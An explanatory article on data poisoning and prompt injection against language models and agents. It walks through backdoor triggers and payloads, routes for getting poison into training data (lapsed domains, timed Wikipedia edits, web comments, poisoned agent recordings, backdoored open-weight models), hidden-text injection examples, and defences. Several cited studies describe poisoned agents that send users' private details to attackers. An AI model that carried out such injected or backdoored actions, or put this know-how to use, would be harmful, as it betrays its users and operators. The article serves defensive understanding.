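# Data poisoning and prompt injection: why they are hard to detect, and how to build systems that withstand them

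## What data poisoning and prompt injection are

Data poisoning and prompt injection are two ways of attacking an AI system through the text it takes in. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters a model's training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In prompt injection, the attacker leaves the model unchanged but adds text to its input while it is in use, for instance through a web page or an email, and the model then follows the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the company that runs the service). Poisoning is the older attack, and researchers were already using it to corrupt spam filters in the 2000s. Prompt injection came with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both attacks have become more serious as companies give these models access to mailboxes, browsers and command lines.

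### From web text to an assistant that acts

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, describes pretraining as usually the first stage. The model repeatedly predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the open internet. The taxonomy cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. A pretrained model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant.

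Post-training makes the pretrained model useful. In supervised fine-tuning, the model again learns to predict the next token, but on a much smaller set of carefully written answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to steer the model towards the kind they prefer. A common way to do this is to train a separate reward model to predict the human choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers combine these methods in different ways. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built small command-line assistants by pretraining on 100 billion tokens of web text, fine-tuning on worked examples, training directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and finishing with reinforcement learning on shell tasks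 whose results a program could check.

Anyone with a website can write text that ends up in pretraining data. Post-training data is harder for outsiders to reach because developers usually curate it privately. However, Vassilev and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and preference data sometimes come from large numbers of human participants, any of whom could be an attacker.

A trained model only produces text. An agent is a model connected to tools that act on its output. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The model writes a request to search the mailbox, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then writes its next request,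 perhaps to open one of the messages, and the loop continues until the file exists. This loop matters for security because the software carries out what the model writes, so a bad output can delete a file or send a message. The loop also puts the emails into the model's input alongside the user's request, although strangers wrote some of them.

### Data poisoning

Suppose a firm has an office assistant that reads incoming email and summarizes each message. A prankster wants the summaries to mention ducks. Long before the firm bought the assistant, the prankster posted several hundred web pages of invented office advice, each saying that a summary of any message about the summer picnic ends with a fact about ducks. A developer's crawler collected these pages along with everything else, and the developer trained the assistant's model on them. Now, when a colleague sends an ordinary email about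 the picnic, the summary ends with a fact about ducks, while all other summaries are normal.

The prankster has planted a backdoor, which is one of several aims an attacker might have in poisoning data. A cruder aim is to make the model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the attacker sent spam filled with words from legitimate mail. The filter trained on those messages and began to block legitimate mail too. Owners tend to notice this kind of damage because accuracy falls.

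An attacker may also want a small, lasting bias that anyone might encounter in ordinary use. For example, the office assistant might describe one catering company a little too warmly in every summary that mentions it. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of poisoned fine-tuning data, uses training examples whose answers contain a year, an animal, a place or a name that the attacker chose. The attacker can insert one fixed word, such as Guatemala, or any member of a class, such as any country in Central America. If a bias appears only on one topic, that topic is in effect a trigger, and the distinction between a bias and a backdoor becomes less clear.

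A backdoor proper has two parts. The trigger is the condition that sets it off (an email about the picnic), and the payload is what the model then does (the fact about ducks). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, wrote the definition down for image classifiers. Let $f$ be the backdoored model and $f_{honest}$ the model that honest training would have produced, and let $P(x)=1$ when the input $x$ contains the trigger. The attacker wants

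$$accuracy(f, D_{valid}) \ge a_{min} \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = l(x) \neq f_{honest}(x) \ \text{ whenever } P(x)=1$$

where $D_{valid}$ is the set of examples that the buyer keeps back for testing, $a_{min}$ is the accuracy below which the buyer would reject the model, and $l(x)$ is the attacker's chosen answer. The left-hand condition is what separates a backdoor from general damage. The model has to pass the buyer's tests, and the attacker has to arrange this without seeing the test data.

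In language models, triggers and payloads can take many forms. Hu and colleagues tried a string of rare punctuation marks that never appears in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent will read it. They also tried any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own computer supplies. In both cases the payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server, so the attacker could change what the backdoor does after training had ended. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models so that one particular person's natural voice was the trigger, with nothing added to the recording.

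Researchers usually describe such an attack with two numbers. The poison rate is the share of the training material, measured in tokens or examples, that the attacker controls. The attack success rate is the share of triggered trials in which the payload appears. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. With the file-path trigger, their largest agent (4 billion weights) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The rate of malicious commands on a standard set of ordinary shell requests was 0.0%. The poison rate can be misleading, though. Anthropic and two British research institutes found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried.

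### Prompt injection

This time, the same office assistant uses a model whose training data nobody has tampered with. The prankster sends the firm an email about printer paper. Below the signature, in white type on a white background, is an instruction to end any summary of the message with a fact about ducks. A person reading the email sees nothing odd, but the assistant's input includes the white text, and the assistant ends its summary with a fact about ducks.

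This works because the program around the assistant joins the operator's instructions, the user's request and the email into one long prompt, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Developers train models to give more weight to the operator's words than to an email's, but that only makes a model less likely to obey the email.

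The printer-paper email is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker never uses the assistant and reaches it through material it reads. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, an employee might type something that makes the assistant ignore the operator's rule to keep summaries under a hundred words. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) collects early cases of direct injection. In one, a model prompted to translate text stopped translating when the text contained an order to do something else. In another, a recruitment company's Twitter bot answered any post about remote work, and strangers soon had it repeating nonsense. Vassilev and colleagues use "jailbreak" to mean a direct attack that aims to get past restrictions on what a model will produce.

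Direct and indirect injection have different victims. In a direct injection, the user acts against the operator and often just gets an answer that the operator did not want to give. An indirect injection frequently harms the user, because the assistant can access that user's files and mailbox.

### What they share and where they differ

In both versions of the duck story, somebody without a password or account at the firm changed what its assistant does by writing text and leaving it where a machine would pick it up. The two summaries might be identical, so someone who saw only the summary could not tell which attack had taken place.

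| | Data poisoning | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before or during training, possibly years before the effect | While the model is in use |
| Where the fault lies | In the weights | In the input |
| How long it lasts | As long as anyone uses those weights, unless later training removes it | Usually as long as the text stays in the model's input |
| Whom it reaches | Everyone who uses the model, or everyone who meets the trigger | Whoever's assistant reads the text |
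| Who can see the evidence | Mainly the developer, who holds the training data | The recipient and the operator, who hold the input |

The injection is easier for the firm to investigate than the poisoning because the firm still has the email that caused it. An employee who looks at the email's raw text can find the white sentence, delete the message and warn others, although attackers can make this harder by encoding the instruction or hiding it in a picture. After the poisoning, the firm has a harmless email about a picnic and the model itself, which is a file of several billion numbers. The poisoned web pages are somewhere in a training set that the firm has never seen, and Vassilev and colleagues note that few developers publish key details of their data sources.

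The attacks also require different things of the attacker. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) judged that indirect injection needs less skill and money than a backdoor, and almost no control over the model. A poisoner has to guess what data a developer will collect, then wait for the developer to collect it. Because the assumptions about the attacker differ so much, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of how well existing benchmarks cover attacks on language models, left 414 types of training-phase attack out of its classification.

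The distinction between data poisoning and prompt injection is less clear than the table suggests. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an assistant with long-term memory can save an injected instruction and read it again in later sessions, so an injection can persist after the email that carried it is gone. The terms also overlap. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) uses "test-time poisoning" for attacks that tamper with prompts and worked examples but leave the weights alone, and Vassilev and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting a document in a collection that a model searches. Asking whether the weights changed settles most such cases. If they did not, the attack behaves like a prompt injection, even if it is called poisoning.

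An attacker can also combine data poisoning and prompt injection. Hu and colleagues tested a rare-string trigger by placing it inside ticket excerpts, chat messages and log files, which is also how an injection would reach the model. Krčo and colleagues used a poisoned model to deliver an injection to another model. Their backdoored speech recogniser added a malicious instruction to the transcript whenever the target spoke. The transcript then went to an agent running on an unmodified commercial model, which carried out the harmful action in up to 87.5% of cases.

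### Early history

Vassilev and colleagues date the earliest known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how to calculate a damaging training example for a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. The method starts with a mislabelled example and repeatedly moves it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, recomputing the classifier each time. With 100 images of handwritten digits as training data, one such example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Krčo and colleagues trace hidden trojans in neural networks back to 2013, but Gu and colleagues brought backdoors to wide attention in 2017. Their road-sign classifier mistook a stop sign with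 a yellow Post-it note on it for a speed limit sign, yet lost less than 1% of its accuracy on unmarked signs. Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter. Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4. They also described how an email assistant that can both read and send messages might spread an injection from one mailbox to the next.

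### Access and kinds of defence

How much an attacker or a defender can do depends on what they can see. With white-box access, they can inspect a model's weights and internal activity, while black-box access shows them only its inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for an attacker who also knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the learning algorithm and the data. Hu and colleagues assumed one who knew nothing about the model and could only add documents to the corpus. Among defenders, a developer has white-box access to its own model, but a firm that rents the model over the internet has only black-box access.

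A model-level defence depends on the model behaving correctly. *RATION* (2026) gives the example of StruQ, which puts trusted instructions and untrusted data into a fixed format and trains the model to tell them apart. An office assistant could similarly be trained to ignore requests it finds in emails. A system-level defence relies on ordinary software and permissions, which apply regardless of what the model writes. Progent, another of *RATION*'s examples, checks each tool call against written rules about which tools the agent may use and with what arguments. If such rules stopped an office assistant from sending email outside the firm, an injected request to forward the accounts to an outsider would fail even if the model obeyed it.

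Some authors sort defences by location and count anything outside the main model as system-level. They would group a second AI model that screens emails for suspicious instructions with the permission rules. But the second model only protects the assistant if it judges the emails correctly, so for security purposes it has more in common with training the assistant to resist. Christodorescu and colleagues add a user level, such as asking a person to approve sensitive actions.

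*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) says that a resistant model would be the cleanest solution, since every agent built on it would be protected, but reports that developers find it very hard to train one that stays useful. The main reason to rely on system-level defences instead is that they work with any model and can be much stronger. However, they take engineering effort, and rules strict enough to stop an attack can block legitimate steps in a complicated task.

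## How poisoned data and models reach a developer

The prankster who posted pages about picnics and ducks had to hope that a crawler would collect them. Researchers long skipped the question of how poisoned data gets into a training set. They gave the attacker control of part of the set and measured the damage. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could get material into a dataset without guessing what a crawler would collect. Later work identified public comments, recorded agent sessions and whole downloaded models as further routes.

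### Web pages that change hands

Many large image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from those addresses. Publishers distribute addresses instead of images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, but a developer may then download a different picture from the one the publisher saw. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this difference split-view poisoning. In the simplest version, the attacker buys domains whose owners have let them lapse and then controls what appears at every listed address on those domains, while the captions stay as the publisher recorded them.

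At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend less than $60 a year on lapsed domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset the team priced. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. New datasets had the same problem. COYO-700M's publishers spent nearly a year collecting it, and by the day they released it, lapsed domains costing under $1,000 hosted 0.1% of its images.

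To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the team bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and answered every request for a picture with an error message. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then swapped 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of trials. The team looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned the public datasets this way and found none.

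To defend against this route, the publisher can list a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact contents of a file, beside each address. The downloading program then discards any picture whose hash differs. This stops split-view poisoning completely if the publisher computed the hashes before the attacker replaced any pictures, but it also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 copy of one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes, because websites resize and recompress images. Looser hashes tolerate such changes, but an attacker can craft a picture that matches one.

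Hashes also help only if someone checks them. Two of the older face datasets came with hashes, but almost all the popular download scripts ignored them. Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, who added hashes to six datasets, and the team wrote a hash-checking option for the most widely used download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

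### Edits timed before a snapshot

Wikipedia distributes its articles as complete snapshots, so everyone who downloads a given snapshot gets the same text. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but any vandalism present when the snapshot program copies a page stays in that snapshot permanently. An attacker therefore needs to know when the program will copy a particular article.

English Wikipedia makes its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several copying jobs run in parallel, and each works through its block of articles in order at a steady speed. If $t_i$ is the moment when a job copies article $i$, and $t_0$ is the start of the whole snapshot, then

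$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,prev} - t_{0,prev})$$

where "prev" marks the times from the previous snapshot. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions came within about 30 minutes of their best reconstruction of the true time. They also found that about 32% of the edits that volunteers undid had stood for over an hour. From the two distributions they estimated that an attacker could get a malicious edit into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%, partly because smaller Wikipedias have more predictable snapshots. They never edited Wikipedia to test any of this, and they expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

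One remedy is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours. Volunteers take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a bad edit would be in place for roughly a tenth of the day and would usually miss the snapshot. A better remedy is to delay each snapshot's release and apply trusted moderators' corrections first. Based on measured reversal times, waiting a day would catch about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. An attacker could still choose articles that get little attention, or languages with few moderators, or make changes that no moderator recognises as malicious.

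These remedies require a trusted original or moderators, and the web as a whole has neither. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining corpus. Carlini and colleagues suggested that a developer might trust only what many different websites repeat, which would force an attacker to write on many of them.

### Comments on other people's pages

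Writing on many websites turns out to be easy, because so many of them invite comments. The harder question is how many such comments ever reach a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, built a method named HALFLIFE to estimate this. It multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured})$$

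A page is injectable if an outsider can put text on it. The team scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. To measure the second probability, they took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the real comments with short poisoned questions and answers, averaging about 37 words. They then ran the program that Dolma 3's builders use to extract plain text from web pages. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments and discarded the rest along with menus and other clutter.

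The last probability comes from Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition and odd symbols let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what remained, which leaves about 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. These filters mostly judge the page that the comment sits on. Pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate (7.2%), and when the researchers had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds to get past the filters, survival did not improve significantly.

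An attacker who tries $N$ pages can expect $N \times P(\text{include})$ of them to end up in the corpus. To land the 250 documents that suffice for a backdoor, according to Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000$$

pages. The number sounds large, but most of those 190,000 pages have no comment section, and a program can skip them at once. Only 3.4% would need an actual comment, which is fewer than 7,000 posts.

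The true figure could be higher for several reasons. Graf and colleagues separately found that only about 23% of pages with comments accept them without an account. An attacker unwilling to register would have to search over 800,000 pages to find enough open ones, if those pages survive filtering at the same rate as the others. The researchers posted only to test sites on their own computers, so their estimate doesn't account for spam filters and moderators on real sites. Their sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and a new comment matters only if the crawler returns. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's. Even if an attacker needed ten times as many comments as estimated, that would be tens of thousands, which ordinary comment-spam software can post.

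Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is a larger share than all of Wikipedia makes up in Dolma 3 (0.067%). The 0.13% figure is an upper limit, because reaching it would require an attacker to comment on every page that has comments.

Advertisements did not work as another way to put text on strangers' pages. The team examined over a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before scripts fetch the advertisements, so 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most slots filled, but usually with a separate embedded page whose contents the text extractor could not read. About 5.6% of the advertising units contained readable text, none of it from an advertiser. The study rules out only automated advertising, because it left out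 sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner approves.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents and repeated instructions in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but the trigger string meant to set them off survived in only 6.7%. Plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%. Rewriting is therefore a good defence against backdoors that depend on a strange string. If a developer rewrote its entire corpus, an attacker planting random characters would need around 15 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting does much less against someone who wants the model to prefer one brand, and Graf and colleagues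 found that such claims shift a model's preferences, at least before post-training.

Developers could also strip comments out before training or filter them separately from the article above them. They could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added user text with suspicion. Stripping is the simplest option, but it would throw away a lot of useful discussion. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people post. WordPress runs 85% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings might achieve more than anything a single developer does.

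### Fine-tuning data and recorded agent sessions

Fine-tuning datasets are small, so an attacker needs a larger share of them but far fewer examples in total. Agents have made these datasets more exposed. To teach a cheap model to use a browser, developers often have a stronger "teacher" model use websites, record what it sees and does at each step, and train the cheaper "student" on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) examines three ways an attacker could interfere: selling or sharing poisoned recordings, publishing a base model that already has a backdoor, or tampering with the websites and tools that the teacher uses.

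They tried all three on two benchmarks, τ-Bench (customer-service tasks with tools) and WebArena (browsing tasks). The payload was always a tool call that sent the user's private details or goal to the attacker's server.

| What the attacker supplies | Attack success, τ-Bench | Attack success, WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned recordings | 97.1% with 100 poisoned samples (2.5%) | 99.1% with 454 poisoned samples (1%) |
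| A backdoored base model, which the developer then trains on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Poisoned websites or tools | 100% with 200 poisoned samples (5%) | 91.65% with 1,242 poisoned samples (2.3%) |

With poisoned recordings, the effect appeared suddenly as the number of samples grew. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned samples had no effect and 80 gave an attack success rate of about 1%, but 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, the smallest number of samples with any effect was 225. The poisoned agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who bought the recordings would see its agent improve and have no reason to suspect a problem.

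A developer might screen the recordings first. Boisvert and colleagues tested this with four guardrail models (classifiers that flag unsafe content). The best caught 7.8% of the poisoned τ-Bench samples. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because customer-service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

The third attack turns a prompt injection into data poisoning. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or in a tool's reply, the teacher follows it, and the recording of that mistake is then used to train the student. To check whether this did more than an ordinary injection, the researchers tested the same hidden text on the student without the poisoned training. It worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena, compared with 100% and 91.65% after the poisoned training.

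Screening did better here in one case, where AprielGuard, one of the four guardrail models, caught 69.3% of the poisoned WebArena samples with no false alarms. That would still leave about 370 poisoned samples, which is more than the smallest number that had any effect but fewer than the 454 that worked almost every time. On τ-Bench, AprielGuard caught only 9.7%. The case for this attack is weaker on the poison rate, which the researchers chose themselves. An outsider would have to control enough of what the teacher sees to poison roughly one training sample in forty.

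A supplier can sign its recordings with a private cryptographic key, so that anyone can check that the file comes from the holder of that key and that nobody has changed it since. This protects against tampering on the way, but a dishonest supplier can still sign poisoned recordings. Signing is even less useful when the developer makes its own recordings on poisoned websites. The developer could instead record only on copies of websites that it hosts itself, but its agent would then learn from a much narrower range of pages.

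### Downloaded models

Few companies pretrain their own models. Many start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face also host versions that strangers have modified. Whoever publishes such a version controls all the training that went into it and can poison as much of the data as they want. Boisvert and colleagues poisoned half of the training data for their τ-Bench base model and a quarter for their WebArena one. On τ-Bench, the backdoor still worked over 90% of the time after fine-tuning with up to 5,000 clean samples.

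In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear planted a backdoor in an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100, according to Priyadarshini's *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (2026). TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) identifies Paxton-Fear as a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, which lists *The Register*'s story, adds that the backdoor let an attacker run code remotely and that ten training examples were enough to plant it. Ten is far fewer than the 100 that Boisvert and colleagues needed, presumably because someone who runs the training can repeat the examples and leave out anything that would dilute them. The $100 covers only the training, and the attacker still has to persuade someone to download the model.

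*The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes a similar experiment on five open-weight models with different designs. A researcher added a backdoor to each with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes much less computation to train than the model itself. When the task was to change a file in the Linux kernel, every output from all five models contained the malicious code. The models behaved normally on every other task tested. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of coding agents, also treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as ways to run an attacker's code on a victim's machine.

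Model signing is the best control for this route. If the original developer signs its weights, a company can check that it has the original and reject a doctored copy with a similar name. Signing does not protect a company that deliberately chooses a stranger's modified version, because the stranger can sign that too. Some models also need custom program files that run as the model loads. Ordinary code scanners can examine those files, but they cannot find a backdoor in the weights, which contain no code.

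### What a valid signature leaves open

Official guidance mostly recommends the controls already described. NIST's 2025 taxonomy suggests that publishers of web datasets issue hashes and that downloaders check them. In May 2025 the US agency CISA, with the NSA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, published advice on AI data security. It asks organisations to track where their data came from, verify it with hashes and sign later revisions. A bill of materials extends this record-keeping to the finished model by listing the datasets, base models and software used to build it, ideally with a version and a hash for each. If one of these later turns out to be bad, the company can find out which of its models used it.

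All of this provides provenance, and ordinary software has had a similar system for longer. On npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, a package can have a signed statement of which source code it came from and which automated process built it. SLSA, a widely used standard for such statements, grades how well the build process was protected.

In June 2026 a worm called Miasma spread through npm in packages with valid provenance attestations. Tenable, a security company, counted at least 89 compromised packages between 1 and 5 June, including some from Red Hat, and reported that the malicious versions carried genuine attestations at SLSA Build Level 3, the highest grade. It traced the outbreak to a stolen developer credential. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, described how one compromised account and one automated build process published 32 infected packages.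 Semgrep's *Miasma v2* (2026) found 57 packages with more than 286 malicious versions between them in the second wave. Semgrep wrote that the worm forged provenance, but by Tenable's account the signatures were real, and the build software had signed what it built.

Microsoft (2026) documented the same failure in July, in an attack on the AsyncAPI project. A badly configured workflow ran code from a stranger's proposed change and exposed the access token of the project's bot. The attacker used the token to add unauthorised code to branches that publish automatically, and the project's legitimate release process built and signed the packages. The signatures correctly showed that the packages came from the project's source code and build process, but they did not show whether anyone had approved the code. JFrog's *Miasma Worm Returns to npm* links this attack to the June worm but notes that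 the payload and infrastructure were different.

Miasma infected software packages, and nobody has reported a comparable outbreak in training data. But signed datasets and models have the same limitation. The poisoned websites in Boisvert and colleagues' third attack show it more clearly, because the attacker does not need to steal a credential. The developer's own teacher model makes the recordings on the developer's computers, so an accurate provenance record would list the developer as the source. The record becomes useful once somebody discovers the poison, because it shows which recordings came from the bad website and which models need retraining.

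## How few poisoned documents are enough, and what later training removes

Hashes, signatures and filters keep some poison out of a training set, but a developer who trains on the open web has to assume that some gets in. Researchers used to express the dangerous amount as a poison rate, often assumed to be 0.1% of the training tokens. Larger models are trained on more text, so at a fixed rate an attacker would need more poisoned documents as models grew, making the attack less practical. The 250-document study overturned this reasoning for one simple backdoor. Experiments with more harmful backdoors, and with post-training, have given less consistent results.

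### How a few examples can teach a rule

Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to improve the model's predictions on one batch of documents. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the pull on that token's score is proportional to $1-p$. This factor is 0.01 for a token that the model already gives a probability of 99%, but nearly 1 for a payload token that has never followed the trigger in training. A poisoned document can therefore change the weights more than its length would suggest.

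The change also stays mostly confined to inputs that contain the trigger. Take a single layer of the model, and let $h$ be the activity entering that layer while the model reads a poisoned document. The update to the layer's weights $W$ is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, e\, h^{\top}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $e$ is the error signal at the layer's output. When the model later reads a different text, with activity $h'$, this update changes the layer's output by

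$$\Delta W\, h' = -\eta\, e\,(h \cdot h')$$

The factor $h \cdot h'$ is large when the two texts produce similar activity and close to zero when they don't. A rare trigger produces unusual activity, so the update mainly affects other texts with the same trigger.

Some overlap remains because all texts have something in common, so the first poisoned documents make the payload slightly more likely everywhere. Clean documents soon reverse this, since each continues with something other than the payload. But they don't contain the trigger, so they do little to reverse the part of the change that depends on it. The poisoned documents also all change the model in the same direction, whereas the effects of typing errors and garbled pages largely cancel out. After enough poisoned examples, the model produces the payload when the trigger appears and otherwise behaves almost as before.

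Real training is more complicated than one layer and one step, but a result from Davies and Gal fits this account. Just after they poisoned a model, strings that only resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor too. Further training on clean text quickly stopped this, while the real trigger lost its effect much more slowly.

### The 250-document study

Alexandra Souly and twelve colleagues, including Davies and Gal, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 study of how best to use a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of size and data. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, using three random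 seeds for each count.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. A model that learned this pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The gibberish differed in every document, so the model could not memorise a fixed phrase and had to learn to treat all tokens as roughly equally likely after the trigger.

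To measure this, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The team had the models continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity by more than 50.

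The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. The larger model trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this made no clear difference. The threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, but the team didn't test any number in between.

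In a second set of experiments, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned samples the model had seen largely determined the attack success rate.

The number of poisoned samples needed does depend on how they are spread across training batches. When the team packed many into the same batch, the model needed more of them. When batches contained only poison, it took four batches (about 4,000 samples) to reach a high success rate. Each batch produces only one update, so Davies and Gal suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that include poison. Because developers shuffle their data, documents that an attacker scatters across the web would end up spread over many batches, where fewer are needed.

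The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them, and increased the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They then fitted a curve to the results:

$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this curve, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, and about 34 out of 100,000. Other formulas would fit the data nearly as well, so the exact form means little, but the weak effect of $n$ is clear. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a language-switching backdoor needed 50 to 90 examples at all three dataset sizes. The size of the training steps mattered much more. Multiplying it by 16 cut the number of examples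 needed from 90 to 20.

*Gaperon* (2025) extends the range of model sizes tested. It describes a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data to make the models switch languages. It reports that the triggers worked over 89% of the time in the 1.5-billion-weight model and over 98% of the time in the 8-billion and 24-billion ones. The developers wanted to give other researchers a test case and did not look for the smallest amount of poison that would work.

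Attackers who want only to make a model worse need far more poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether a share $\epsilon$ of the tokens was random poison. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text, $\Delta$, roughly followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\epsilon^{a}$. They proved that $a$ should be 2 under standard smoothness assumptions, so halving the poison rate would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they explain this with a simplified model in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. The share matters in their theory because clean and poisoned examples compete over the same predictions, while a backdoor with a rare trigger faces no such competition.

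### What clean training removes

The gibberish backdoor is more a nuisance than a danger. Davies and Gal chose it, and the language switch, because they could measure both during pretraining. They could not have measured a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful questions at that stage, because a model without safety training answers them anyway. They also did not put their 72 models through realistic post-training, so the study does not show how many of those backdoors would have reached users.

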